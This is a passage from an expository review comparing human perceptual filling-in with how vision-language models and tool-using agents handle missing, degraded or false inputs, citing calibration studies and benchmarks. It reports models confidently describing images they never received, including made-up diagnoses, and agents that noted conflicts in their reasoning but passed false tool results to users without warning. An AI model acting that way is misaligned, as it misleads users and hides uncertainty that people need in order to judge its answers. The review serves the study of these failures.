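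People don't always trust central vision more than side vision. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026) describes a task in which people identified scenes as deserts, beaches, mountains or forests. At equal accuracy, they were more confident with side vision, which is good at taking in whole scenes. Confidence may therefore follow what each part of the eye usually does well, and fail to adjust when darkness changes that. Neither pattern explains the preference at the blind spot, because Ehinger's two discs were equally far from the centre of vision.

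### Interrupted tones and covered shapes

Hearing has gaps too. If a burst of noise covers a short silence in a tone, people usually hear the tone continue through the noise. Baykan, Mamassian and Schütz (2025), in *Confidence in auditory perceptual completion*, tested this in two experiments with 20 people each, and 16 people took part in both. Some of the noise was close enough in pitch to the tone to mask the silence, while some was much higher and left the silence audible.

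In the second experiment, people recognised an interrupted tone 98% of the time with the high noise but only 13% of the time with the masking noise. Continuous and interrupted tones were equally common, so when people reported a continuous tone, they were right about 98% of the time with the high noise and 51% with the masking noise. Their confidence barely reflected this difference. They were surer of their judgment of a continuous tone with high noise than of an interrupted tone with masking noise only 60% of the time. They trusted the filled-in tone almost as much as the truly continuous one, whereas people in the blind-spot study trusted the filled-in version more.

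The same researchers got a different result with shapes. In *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* (Baykan, Mamassian and Schütz, 2026), people judged four kinds of line: a complete line, one with a gap, one with a white disc over its middle, and an illusory line created by two black discs.

- In the first experiment, 46 people judged which way each line tilted. They were about equally accurate with complete, broken and covered lines, but slightly more confident with complete ones.
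- In the second, 37 people judged whether two halves of a line were aligned. Average confidence, in standard deviations from each person's mean, was 1.09 for complete lines, −0.51 for lines with a gap, −0.47 for covered lines and −0.11 for illusory ones.
- In the third, 55 people judged whether the middle of a line ran in the same direction as its ends. They were right 99% of the time with complete lines and 50% with the others, where the middle was missing or hidden. They were surer of their judgment of the complete line in 90% to 93% of comparisons.

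The last figure is partly due to the researchers excluding anyone who preferred the complete line in 68% of comparisons or fewer. The first two experiments did not use that exclusion rule, and including everyone in them gave similar results.

People tended to see the covered and illusory lines as unbroken. In the third experiment, they reported a break in 34% of covered lines and 18% of illusory ones, compared with 66% of lines with a visible gap. Yet they were no more confident in their judgments of covered and illusory lines than in their judgments of lines with a visible gap. The brain can therefore fill something in without making people more confident about what they see.

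### Whether people notice the gap

Baykan and colleagues suggest that confidence falls when people are aware that information is missing. People easily see the white disc over a line, but they don't notice the blind spot, the night-time gap or the masked silence. The disc is like a stuck detector with a warning light, and the other gaps are like one without. Another possible explanation is that people trust completions of gaps in their own senses but not of gaps in the world. The results with tones are evidence against this, because the silence was in the sound itself and people still trusted what they heard.

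People do not always become less confident when they can see that part of their view is blocked. In *Underestimation of the number of hidden objects*, people compared the number of objects in two scenes, with part of the view sometimes covered. They were about as confident with covered scenes as with fully visible ones, and failed to allow for what might be behind the cover.

Confidence may also depend on how consistently people give the same answer. In the first tone experiment, consistency explained confidence ratings better than accuracy did. People can be consistent without being accurate, for example if they always hear an interrupted tone as continuous. But consistency can't be the whole explanation, because in the first two line experiments people were still more confident with complete lines after the researchers controlled for consistency.

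The studies also differ in how strongly the brain fills in the gap. *Stronger perceptual filling-in of spatiotemporal information in the blind spot* found more filling-in at the blind spot than for covered or deleted parts of an image. A cleaner test would keep the filled-in image the same and change only whether people know about the gap, for example by telling them when a disc falls in the blind spot.

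High confidence in filled-in areas may do little harm in everyday life. The other eye normally covers the blind spot, and most surfaces continue across such a small area. Someone who is 95% sure of what is in the blind spot may be right 95% of the time outside the laboratory, but overconfident in an experiment that hides patches there.

### Denying blindness and doubting visions

People with Anton syndrome are blind but deny it or are unaware of it. They usually have damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain, often from strokes, but their eyes may still react to light. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects but denied any loss of sight and made up descriptions of her surroundings, much as some vision-language models describe images they never received. *Anton syndrome* (Romozzi,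 Lucioli and colleagues, 2022) reports on an 83-year-old man who said he could see although he had lost vision in every quarter of his visual field.

Nobody knows why these patients deny their blindness. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* favours the theory that damage to nerve fibres disconnects parts of the brain. If so, the parts that form beliefs about sight may get no signal that it has failed. Doctors can't rely on the patient's account, and *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* stresses the need for brain scans, partly because denial can hide how severe the loss is.

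Charles Bonnet syndrome is nearly the reverse of Anton syndrome, in which people without any working vision can be confident that they see. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have lost some or all of their sight, often through eye disease, and see patterns, faces or figures that aren't there, but they usually know that these aren't real. They may work this out because they know their sight is poor, or because a figure makes no sound and can't be touched. A vivid visual experience therefore doesn't have to produce a confident belief that what is seen is real.

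Single cases can show that such a separation is possible, but not how common it is, because doctors publish striking cases, and we can't tell from a report on one patient who denies being blind how many similar patients admit it. Even an unselected group would need to be fairly large. If 5 of 10 patients with the same brain damage denied their blindness, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Clinicians often diagnose Charles Bonnet syndrome only in patients who recognise their visions as unreal, so a group of diagnosed patients can't be used to estimate how often people with sight loss are deceived by what they see.

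## What do vision-language models do when the image is missing or degraded?

A vision-language model converts an image into a series of tokens and processes them together with the words of the question. If an upload fails or a program doesn't attach the file, the model receives only the words. The wording may not show that the image is missing, because a question about the fracture in a chest X-ray reads the same with or without the X-ray. Unlike a robot with an undetectably dead detector, the model still has evidence of the loss, because its input contains no image tokens, but many models do not act on that evidence.

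### Describing images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about pictures that were not attached. The questions cover 20 categories, including X-rays, plants and licence plates. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty, and the researchers counted replies that did neither as "mirages". All the leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

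The replies were often very specific. When asked what a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported 98 people in a crowd.

The scoring is rough. A reply that gave general information without describing any picture would count as a mirage, while a single hedge was enough to avoid the label. GPT-5 also judged its own replies along with those of competing models.

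The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt. When the researchers told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' chat apps reported that an image was missing more often than the same models did through their APIs, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" brought the mirage rate in the apps back up.

That line also appeared in an experiment on medical images. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to make a diagnosis from five kinds of missing image, such as a brain scan or a photograph of a mole, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, together outnumbered them. The prompt falsely stated that there was an attachment, so the experiment combined a missing input with a faulty one. The same combination could occur in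 a real system if the software counts an attachment that never loads.

### What the text alone gives away

The researchers also tested four models on six standard sets of questions about images and videos, without showing them the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. Some of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses, because most of the questions are multiple choice. The table shows results for three of the sets, calculated from the paper's counts of correct answers.

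| Question set | Random guessing | GPT-5.1 without images | GPT-5.1 with images | Gemini 3 Pro without images | Gemini 3 Pro with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 48% | 76% | 45% | 81% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 44% | 66% | 38% | 78% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 44% | 62% | 32% | 69% |

If we subtract the score for random guessing, GPT-5.1 kept about half of its accuracy without images and Gemini 3 Pro kept 25% to 35%. Text alone therefore accounts for much of the accuracy, but less than the headline figure implies. The counts also conflict with the paper's claim that every model's accuracy without images was greater than its gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without images and gained 37 points with them.

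A model trained to answer without images can extract much more from the text. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same collection, it beat all the leading vision-language models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. This is evidence that the questions' wording and answer options contain patterns a model can learn. It doesn't show that the model could help a patient, since a real X-ray doesn't come with four answer options.

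A well-calibrated model can still answer correctly without an image, just as the greyscale robot can judge ripeness from size. The calibration error arises when the model is as confident without the image as with it. If GPT-5.1 answered every MMMU-Pro question with 76% confidence and one image in ten were missing, it would be overconfident by 28 points on the questions without images, but its pooled ECE would be only 0.03.

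To test vision more fairly, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each set. With images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, compared with 61.5% on the full set. This drop makes the model's use of images look worse than it is. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions, so the filter removes many questions that a model answered correctly by luck. The 15.4% score is also below the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests that the filter kept questions whose text points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues advise against treating these scores as absolute measures.

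### Telling the model that the image is missing

Telling an agent that the image is missing takes away no information about the answer. An ideal agent would therefore give the same best answer as it did before being told, with the confidence that the text alone supports.

GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three sets in the table when the researchers added an instruction that told it the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy fell in 23 subjects, rose in 5 and stayed the same in 2. If the instruction made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

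Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two ways. It can exploit hidden patterns in the questions when it proceeds as if an image were present, but it reasons more cautiously from what the question says when it treats its answer as a guess. Consistent with this, they found that naming the question set in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, as it would if the model had learned patterns specific to that set.

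The drop could also be due to how the model was prompted. The new instruction asked for a reason as well as a guess, and it conflicted with an earlier instruction to answer from the image. A model told to guess may also reason less thoroughly about the question. The comparison used only GPT-5.1 and measured accuracy rather than confidence, so it can't show whether the warning made the model better calibrated. It does show that people who build image tests can't rely on asking a model to guess to find every question that can be answered without the image.

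### Signs of a mirage inside the model

A model might also ignore an image it did receive. This is harder to detect, because the reply looks the same as one based on the image. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in the internal activity of two open models, with 2 billion and 32 billion parameters.

They first needed examples of mirage-like and sound replies, so they asked each question with and without its image. If both replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the one given with the image as mirage-like. If the model was asked without the image and said it couldn't answer, they labelled its reply with the image as sound. They also reworded each question four times. Sometimes one wording produced a mirage-like reply and another a sound one, which gave them two replies about the same image with opposite labels.

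They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict the label from the model's internal activity. On the matched replies from all the question sets, a simple probe was right 72% of the time for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that used the difference in activity between two matched replies reached 92% and 77%. But a monitor in a working system would usually have only one reply to examine, so 72% and 61% are a better guide to its performance.

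The labels are also uncertain. If a model reads an X-ray properly but reaches the same answer it would have guessed without the image, this method would label its reply a mirage.

The best probes did better on radiology questions, whose text contains few clues, than on the other question sets. From this, Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that in some mirages the model answers from patterns in the text, while in others it builds an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. They present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it by changing the model's internal activity to see whether the mirages stop. If they are right, rewriting test questions would remove only the first kind of mirage.

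### Refusing to answer

A model that notices a missing image can decline to answer, but few models do so consistently. For *OneScene-Bench*, Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,300 questions about pairs of photographs that show the same scene from different viewpoints, then put the questions to four open models without the photographs. Three of the models never refused. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, refused all 300 questions about whether the two views were consistent and 293 of the 300 about which of two objects was closer to a third. But it refused only 21 of the 700 counting questions and gave a number for the rest.

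All the prompts required a fixed answer format, so this alone doesn't explain the difference. The counting prompt was somewhat stricter because it also didn't allow any explanation. Whatever the cause, Gemma 4 can respond to the absence of an image but often doesn't.

The usual scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer, even when the image is missing. Without images, Gemma 4 scored 0% on consistency and 1.7% on distance because of its refusals. The models that never refused scored 50% on consistency and 55% to 64% on distance. One of these models, LLaVA-OneVision-2, got its 50% by answering "yes" to every consistency question, and it did the same when it was given the photographs.

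In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models whether a picture contained a given object. They made it easier to abstain by allowing "unknown" as an answer besides "yes" and "no". The table shows how often each model chose "unknown".

| Model | Normal image | No image | Three quarters blacked out | Mixed with 75% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 1% | 0% | 5% | 81% |
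| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 0% | 9% | 78% |
| Molmo 7B | 1% | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| InternVL3 8B | 0% | 11% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two largest models abstained on about four fifths of very noisy images. This was reasonable, because when they had to answer "yes" or "no" about such images, they were right only 60% and 54% of the time, the lowest scores of the seven models. With no image, they never chose "unknown", even though they were right only 50% and 57% of the time.

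The models' internal probabilities were more informative than their answers. Without an image, the models assigned similar probabilities to "yes" and "no", which was about right because roughly half their answers were correct. A user who saw only a definite "yes" would not know about that uncertainty.

### A description in place of the picture

Sometimes a system loses an image but still has a description of it. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this case on 4,500 questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model. The model described each image in detail and later answered a question from the description alone. They also used an image generator to turn the description back into an image, and gave the model that image instead.

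| What the model received with the question | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 88.3% | 0.088 |
| Written description | 72.3% | 0.254 |
| Image generated from the description | 84.4% | 0.149 |

The generator received only the description, not the original picture, so all it could add was what such scenes usually look like. This may have helped with some questions, but Kim and colleagues conclude that lost information isn't the whole explanation and that the model handles a question better when it comes with an image.

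They describe the generated image as partly restoring calibration, but the model's confidence seems to have hardly changed. If nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence, average confidence is roughly accuracy plus ECE, which gives about 97% with the original image, 98% with the description and 99% with the generated image. On this reading, ECE fell because the model got more answers right.

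Vision-language models can also be poorly calibrated on questions that never had an image. LLaVA adds vision to Vicuna, a text-only model. On written exam questions, Vicuna had an accuracy of 54% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.20, while LLaVA had 40% and 0.42. Both gaps are much smaller in a newer pair of models. Qwen2.5-7B scored 83% with an ECE of 0.034, and its vision-language version scored 81% with an ECE of 0.078.

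To repair LLaVA, Kim and colleagues trained a small module, the Latent Imagination Module, that reads the text and fills the places where image tokens would normally go. It produces features of the kind the model normally receives from an image, without generating a picture. They kept the rest of the model fixed and trained the module on 2,000 written exam questions to produce features that made the right answers more likely. On other questions from the same exams, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.037 and accuracy rose from 40% to 62%. Blank images, random numbers and repeated spaces in the same places didn't produce these gains, so the content of the features matters.

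But at least part of the module's benefit probably comes from teaching the model to answer multiple-choice questions, rather than from replacing the missing image. With the module, LLaVA scored higher than Vicuna, which doesn't use images. On 2,017 science questions with all their pictures removed, LLaVA with the module scored 57% with an ECE of 0.094. This was better than the 55% and 0.305 it got with the real pictures, even though the module had no information about what was in them.

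The module also helped on eight kinds of text task that it wasn't trained on, where average ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.13. Some of these gains may be shallow. When the model had to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, its accuracy rose from 34% to 66%. Those figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model had switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other.

Temperature scaling, a much simpler correction, achieves most of the improvement in calibration on the exam questions. It adjusts all of a model's confidences with a single number fitted to questions with known answers. It reduced LLaVA's ECE from 0.42 to 0.095 without changing its accuracy. The main reason to use the module is therefore its gains in accuracy, which Kim and colleagues have shown only for a 7-billion-parameter model whose successors have much less of the problem.

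### Dark, noisy and covered images

When a degraded image lowers a model's accuracy, so should its confidence fall. Ferdous tested two small models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, on 100 food photographs, each with four possible answers. He degraded the photographs in six ways, including compression, motion blur and glare, at three levels of severity. Neither model lost much accuracy except in severe darkness. The table shows how Qwen2-VL did as the photographs got darker, with added noise. It also compares how well the model's stated confidence and its token probabilities detected errors, measured by AUROC.

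| Brightness | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| 15% | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. It was 0.87 on the darkest photographs, even though the model was right slightly less often than random guessing would have been. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well until the photographs got that dark, then became little better than chance. Their average fell by only 0.057 while accuracy fell by 0.77. SmolVLM's accuracy also fell, from 97% to 42%, and its token probabilities became nearly useless. It gave a readable confidence figure in only one of five trial runs, so Ferdous could not study its stated confidence.

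Temperature scaling worsened calibration in the dark, which was already the worst case, raising ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. Ferdous fitted the correction to normal photographs, where the model stated 90% confidence but was right 99% of the time. The fitted temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so a confidence of 0.90 (9 to 1) becomes 0.99 (81 to 1). This is correct for normal photographs, but in the dark the same correction raises confidence from 0.87 to 0.98. It raises confidence in both conditions because the model states nearly the same figure in each.

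These numbers come from 100 photographs per condition and two of the smallest models in use. The models made so few errors in most conditions that many of the AUROC values are imprecise. The researcher also used only one prompt to elicit confidence from Qwen2-VL, so the constant figure of about 0.9 may depend on that prompt.

Larger models have shown the same tendency. Ferdous describes a 2025 study by Borszukovszki and colleagues of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all now long out of date. The researchers added noise, blur or compression to images at five levels of severity. They found that ECE rose with severity and that the models were overconfident at every level. Models that refused to answer more often were better calibrated, but the four-option food test didn't allow refusals. The companies didn't release token probabilities for these models, so the researchers couldn't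 check whether those probabilities contained a better signal.

Lan and colleagues found that a model's internal probabilities can reflect the loss of visual information even when its answers don't. In each picture, they blacked out the object named in the question, following its outline. The seven models still said the object was there 67% to 94% of the time, compared with 93% to 99% before. The gap between their probabilities of "yes" and "no" narrowed, but usually not enough to change the answer.

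Saying "yes" in this test can be reasonable, because the outline of a baseball glove on a player's hand is good evidence of a glove, and the black patch might be covering one. When the researchers covered a whole rectangle instead, which hid the outline, the models said "yes" only 44% to 84% of the time. In a harder test, the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one, so the right answer was always "no". Six of the models still said "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases.

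Models can also rely less on a degraded input and more on a cleaner one with no visible change in accuracy. Some vision-language models feed image features into the language model at several layers. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) gave the first entry point and the later ones conflicting versions of an image of striped shapes. In Qwen3-VL-32B, the version at the later entry points changed 20% of answers when the first version was sharp and 81% when it was slightly blurred. When the versions did not conflict, every answer stayed correct, even with the first one blurred.

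This resembles precision weighting, but like Ernst and Banks's experiment on sight and touch, it doesn't show whether reported confidence falls too.

### Models of late 2026

The leading models that produced mirages on Phantom-0 now have successors, and most of the other results on missing and degraded images come from small or medium-sized open models. Evidence on the newest models mainly covers their visual perception of intact images and their ability to recognize their own limits.

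Vision-language models see simple things well, but not completely reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 problems that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a problem. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with problems involving text and symbols.

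The drop from about 97% to 86% suggests that the errors are spread across many kinds of problem. Four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time would all be right 89% of the time, which is close to the observed 86%. If the errors were concentrated in a few kinds of problem, the consistent score would have stayed much closer to 97%. Errors this scattered are difficult for an operator to anticipate, but asking the same question again will often expose one, because the answers will disagree.

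The leading models share some limits on harder vision tests. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models failed 16% of 2,876 problems on all three attempts, including 62% of the counting problems. These figures predate the addition of GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual reasoning tasks and attributed 53% to perception and 5% to abstract reasoning.

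Models can allow for these weaknesses only if they know about them, and *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) suggests that they mostly don't. The study asked 27 open and 6 proprietary models to predict what percentage of new questions of a given kind they would answer correctly. The average prediction was about 84%, whether or not the model had been able to answer the examples it was shown. When two visual skills were compared, models predicted a lower score for the one they were worse at in only 52% of pairs with the main set of examples, and in 58% to 68% with other sets. The average performance of the other models was a much better predictor, identifying the weaker skill in 94% of pairs.

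A few models, mostly from Mistral, made the opposite mistake and predicted 0% for many skills, often adding that they couldn't process images, although they can.

Giving a model another image from the same source doesn't reliably correct a misreading either. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested leading models on interactive visual puzzles on a screen, and misreading the screenshot caused 57% of their failures. Even on tasks where the models could see the results of their own actions, misreading caused 85 of 129 failures. A model that misjudges depth in one screenshot may misjudge it again in the next. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of its 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Perception errors accounted for 39 of Gemini's 56 additional failures.

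## What do AI systems do when one of their inputs is false?

A model can receive a sharp photograph and a clear sentence that contradict each other, for example because a caption belongs to another picture or a web page is wrong. Nothing in a false document marks it as false, whereas a missing image at least leaves no image tokens. The model may detect the contradiction without being able to identify which source is wrong, like a pilot whose two altimeters disagree.

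### Weighing an image against a document

In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) tested how models weigh photographs against text. They built GIB-200K, a set of 200,000 questions about photographs, and put 2,000 of them to four open models. In the conflict condition, a question such as "What color is the bus?" came with a photograph of the bus and a document that gave the wrong colour.

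Their standard was the ideal observer, which Ernst and Banks had used for sight and touch. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds between two answers, so the logarithms of the odds add:

shift from both sources = 1 × shift from the image alone + 1 × shift from the document alone.

The researchers used the model's token probabilities to measure each shift. They asked each question with only the photograph, with the document and a blank grey image, with both sources, and with neither. They then replaced the two 1s with the weights that best fitted the model's answers.

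Suppose a photograph alone makes a model favour "red" by 20 to 1, and a document alone makes it favour "orange" by 5 to 1. With no prior preference, an ideal observer would combine the two sources and favour red by 20 to 5, a probability of 80%. The table gives the probability of red under each model's fitted weights. It also gives the ECE on multiple-choice questions across all the study's stress conditions, including blurred images and false documents. The last column gives the share of correct answers that each model changed to the document's claim when a false document replaced the correct one.

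| Model | Weight of image | Weight of document | Probability of "red" in the example | ECE under stress | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 1 | 1 | 80% | – | – |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 85% | 0.21 | 35% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 75% | 0.16 | 48% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 65% | 0.30 | 62% |
| LLaVA-Interleave 0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 62% | 0.20 | 71% |

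The two LLaVA models gave documents too much weight relative to their own reading of each source, InternVL3 gave them too little, and Qwen2-VL was nearly balanced. On 500 of the questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash abandoned 34% of its correct answers, so the problem isn't limited to small open models.

A model with ideal weights can still be miscalibrated. The test takes the model's trust in each source as given and checks only how the model combines the sources. If a model's sensor model for documents is faulty, so that it is 99% sure of whatever a document says, it can combine its sources perfectly and still be confidently wrong whenever the document is false.

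The models also relied on documents more than their accuracy on ordinary questions suggests. They answered 92.5% to 94.2% of questions correctly when given a sharp photograph and a correct document. When the researchers heavily blurred the photograph but kept the correct document, accuracy was 95% to 97%, so much of the original score may have come from reading the document.

A model that gives the document's answer may be biased toward that answer rather than following the document. To check this, Basavaraj and Chandel matched questions in pairs. In one question, the photograph might show a cat while the document's answer is "dog", and in the other the two are swapped. A model that follows documents answers "dog" and then "cat", but one biased toward "dog" gives that answer both times. LLaVA-1.6 followed the document in both halves of 41% of pairs, followed the image in both halves of 19%,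 and gave the same answer twice in the other 41%. The other three models gave the same answer twice in 28% to 35% of pairs. Some of these repeated answers may not reflect a bias, because the two photographs differ. If the dog is easy to see and the cat is not, a model that weighs its evidence sensibly might also answer "dog" twice.

Other experiments support the idea that models add up evidence. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) blurred images and replaced random words in passages to test four different open models. They fitted the two weights on cases where at most one source was degraded, then predicted the models' preferences when both were. The fitted weights explained 69% to 86% of the variation. Weights of 1 explained 48% to 72%, and a rule that follows only the more confident source explained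 45% to 61%. The models therefore seem to blend their sources instead of picking one. Barua and colleagues conclude that what earlier researchers called "blind faith in text" is largely a response to stronger evidence in the text, and that a model can follow the text even if it gives images more weight.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites an experiment in which many of nine models, but not all, gave an image less weight once it was blurred. How much models move away from a degraded input also depends on the task. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) found that on arithmetic problems, five of six open models moved away from degraded text more than from degraded images, while on charts all six moved away from degraded images more.

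### Why falling back on the image can fail

An operator can ask each question twice, with and without the document, and treat a change of answer as a warning. Basavaraj and Chandel tried several rules for what to do next. The table shows how two of these rules changed accuracy, in percentage points, across the four models.

| Rule when the two answers differ | False document | Correct document, heavily blurred image |
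|---|---|---|
| Use the answer from the image alone | +19 to +44 | −47 to −53 |
| Keep the more confident answer | +11 to +22 | −3 to −9 |

Falling back on the image is meant for cases where the document is the faulty source. When the image is unreadable, the rule replaces a correct answer from the document with little more than a guess. For InternVL3, the fallback gains 19 points when the document is false and loses 53 when the image is unreadable, so it helps overall only if false documents are nearly three times as common as unreadable images.

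Keeping the more confident answer gained less when documents were false but lost far less when images were bad. This suggests that the models' confidence carries some information about which source to trust. A third rule, declining to answer, raised accuracy on the remaining questions when documents were false. With blurred images, however, it discarded about half of all questions, most of which the models had been getting right.

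### False results from tools

Language models that act as agents get much of their information from tools. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) secretly falsified the results of three tools and tested 14 models. It measured how often an agent repeated the false content in its final answer (the adoption rate) and how often it did so on questions the model usually answered correctly without the tool (the override rate).

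| Tool | What the researchers falsified | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Wrote a plausible wrong answer into the results | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent (another language model that summarises documents) | Replaced one main claim in the summary | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | Changed every printed number by a factor of up to 2, and reversed the sign in half the problems | 35.5% | 33.5% |

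Adopting a tool's answer is not necessarily a mistake, because tools are meant to supply what the agent doesn't know. It can be reasonable even when the agent has to give up its own answer. Suppose an agent gets 85% of calculations right on its own and its code executor is right 99.8% of the time. If their errors are independent, the executor will be right in about 99% of their disagreements. An agent that expects tools to fail this rarely should normally defer to them, but it will then be wrong every time in an experiment where all the tool results are false.

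That defence doesn't cover obviously implausible results. When the researchers inserted the answer to an unrelated question into the search results, for example naming "11" as the German chancellor, agents still repeated it 12.6% of the time. They adopted 15% of numbers with the wrong sign, compared with 56% of those with the right sign. The correct sign is usually easy to work out, so a wrong one should have made the agents doubt the executor.

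The models relied more on their own answers when problems were easier, with an override rate of 13% for addition and 58% for logarithms. The models also differed widely. GPT-5.4-nano solved 94% of the arithmetic problems without a tool but gave up 60% of the answers it could get right, while Muse-Glimmer-30B solved 93% and gave up 5%.

In a comparison of six models, agents adopted 40.2% of false numbers from the code executor, but only 1.8% when a user supplied the same numbers in the prompt. The source wasn't the only difference, since a model without a tool has to do the calculation itself. Whether the information came from a tool or a user made much less difference for search results and summaries.

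Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted the false answer 49% to 59% of the time and had override rates of 33% to 40%. The override rates are imprecise because the sample was small. For Claude Sonnet 5, the plausible range is 14% to 55%.

### Doubts that don't reach the user

Agents often doubted a false result and passed it on anyway. Two Qwen models provide their full reasoning, which can be checked in the runs where they adopted a false number from the code executor. They noted some conflict or problem in 88% and 96% of these runs, though some of the remarks concerned only formatting or rounding. Their reasoning also contained the correct value in 73% and 64% of the runs, so they often had the right answer available. The smaller model never warned the user in these runs, and the larger one did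 so in 7% of them.

Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false search results or numbers included a warning. Most of those warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B on search questions, and without that model the figure is 1.5%.

In three open models, probes of internal activity distinguished correct code results from falsified ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.99. The information was present but often didn't change the answer, as with the vision-language models whose probabilities shifted when an object disappeared from a picture.

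### Instructions to verify and reliability labels

Yang and colleagues tried adding an instruction to the prompts of six models. The table shows average adoption rates.

| Added instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare results with what you know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
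| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Comparing results with prior knowledge reduced adoption most for search and summaries, but it also made the agents reject correct information more often. When the tools worked properly, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.9% for search and from 68.1% to 63.7% for summaries. The instruction to verify caused no such loss, so Yang and colleagues consider it the better compromise.

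Repeating a call would not have helped much, because the researchers falsified later calls in the same way. A second search returned the same wrong answer, and the code executor multiplied all its numbers for a given problem by the same factor. When one tool repeatedly gives the same answer, the results may share a fault, like readings from altimeters connected to the same blocked tube. A better check is to give the tool a question with a known answer. An agent that told this code executor to print the number 1 would have got back the factor, and could have corrected every other result for that problem by dividing by it.

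Reliability labels had a small effect on how often agents adopted false search results. With an instruction to consider the labels, agents adopted 70.3% of false results labelled "low" reliability and 74.9% of those labelled "high", against 75.4% with no label. Numerical labels had even less effect. Agents adopted 71.5% of false results when the label gave a reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% when it gave 0.95, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the agents had treated 0.10 as the chance that a result was true, they should have rejected most of those results. A fusion program that responded this weakly to a sensor's stated variance would hardly change the sensor's weight when the sensor failed.

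Checking other sources can work when only one source is false, but agents don't always do it. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) created small artificial webs with thousands of articles and placed one false article at the top of an agent's first search. The true articles were still available, and the agent could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, while its average number of tool calls rose only from 6.45 to 6.61. In a small comparison on one of these webs, people's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. The six models in the study are now old. Unlike Yang and colleagues, Shah and Ozgur also asked for a confidence figure, which stayed high as accuracy fell.

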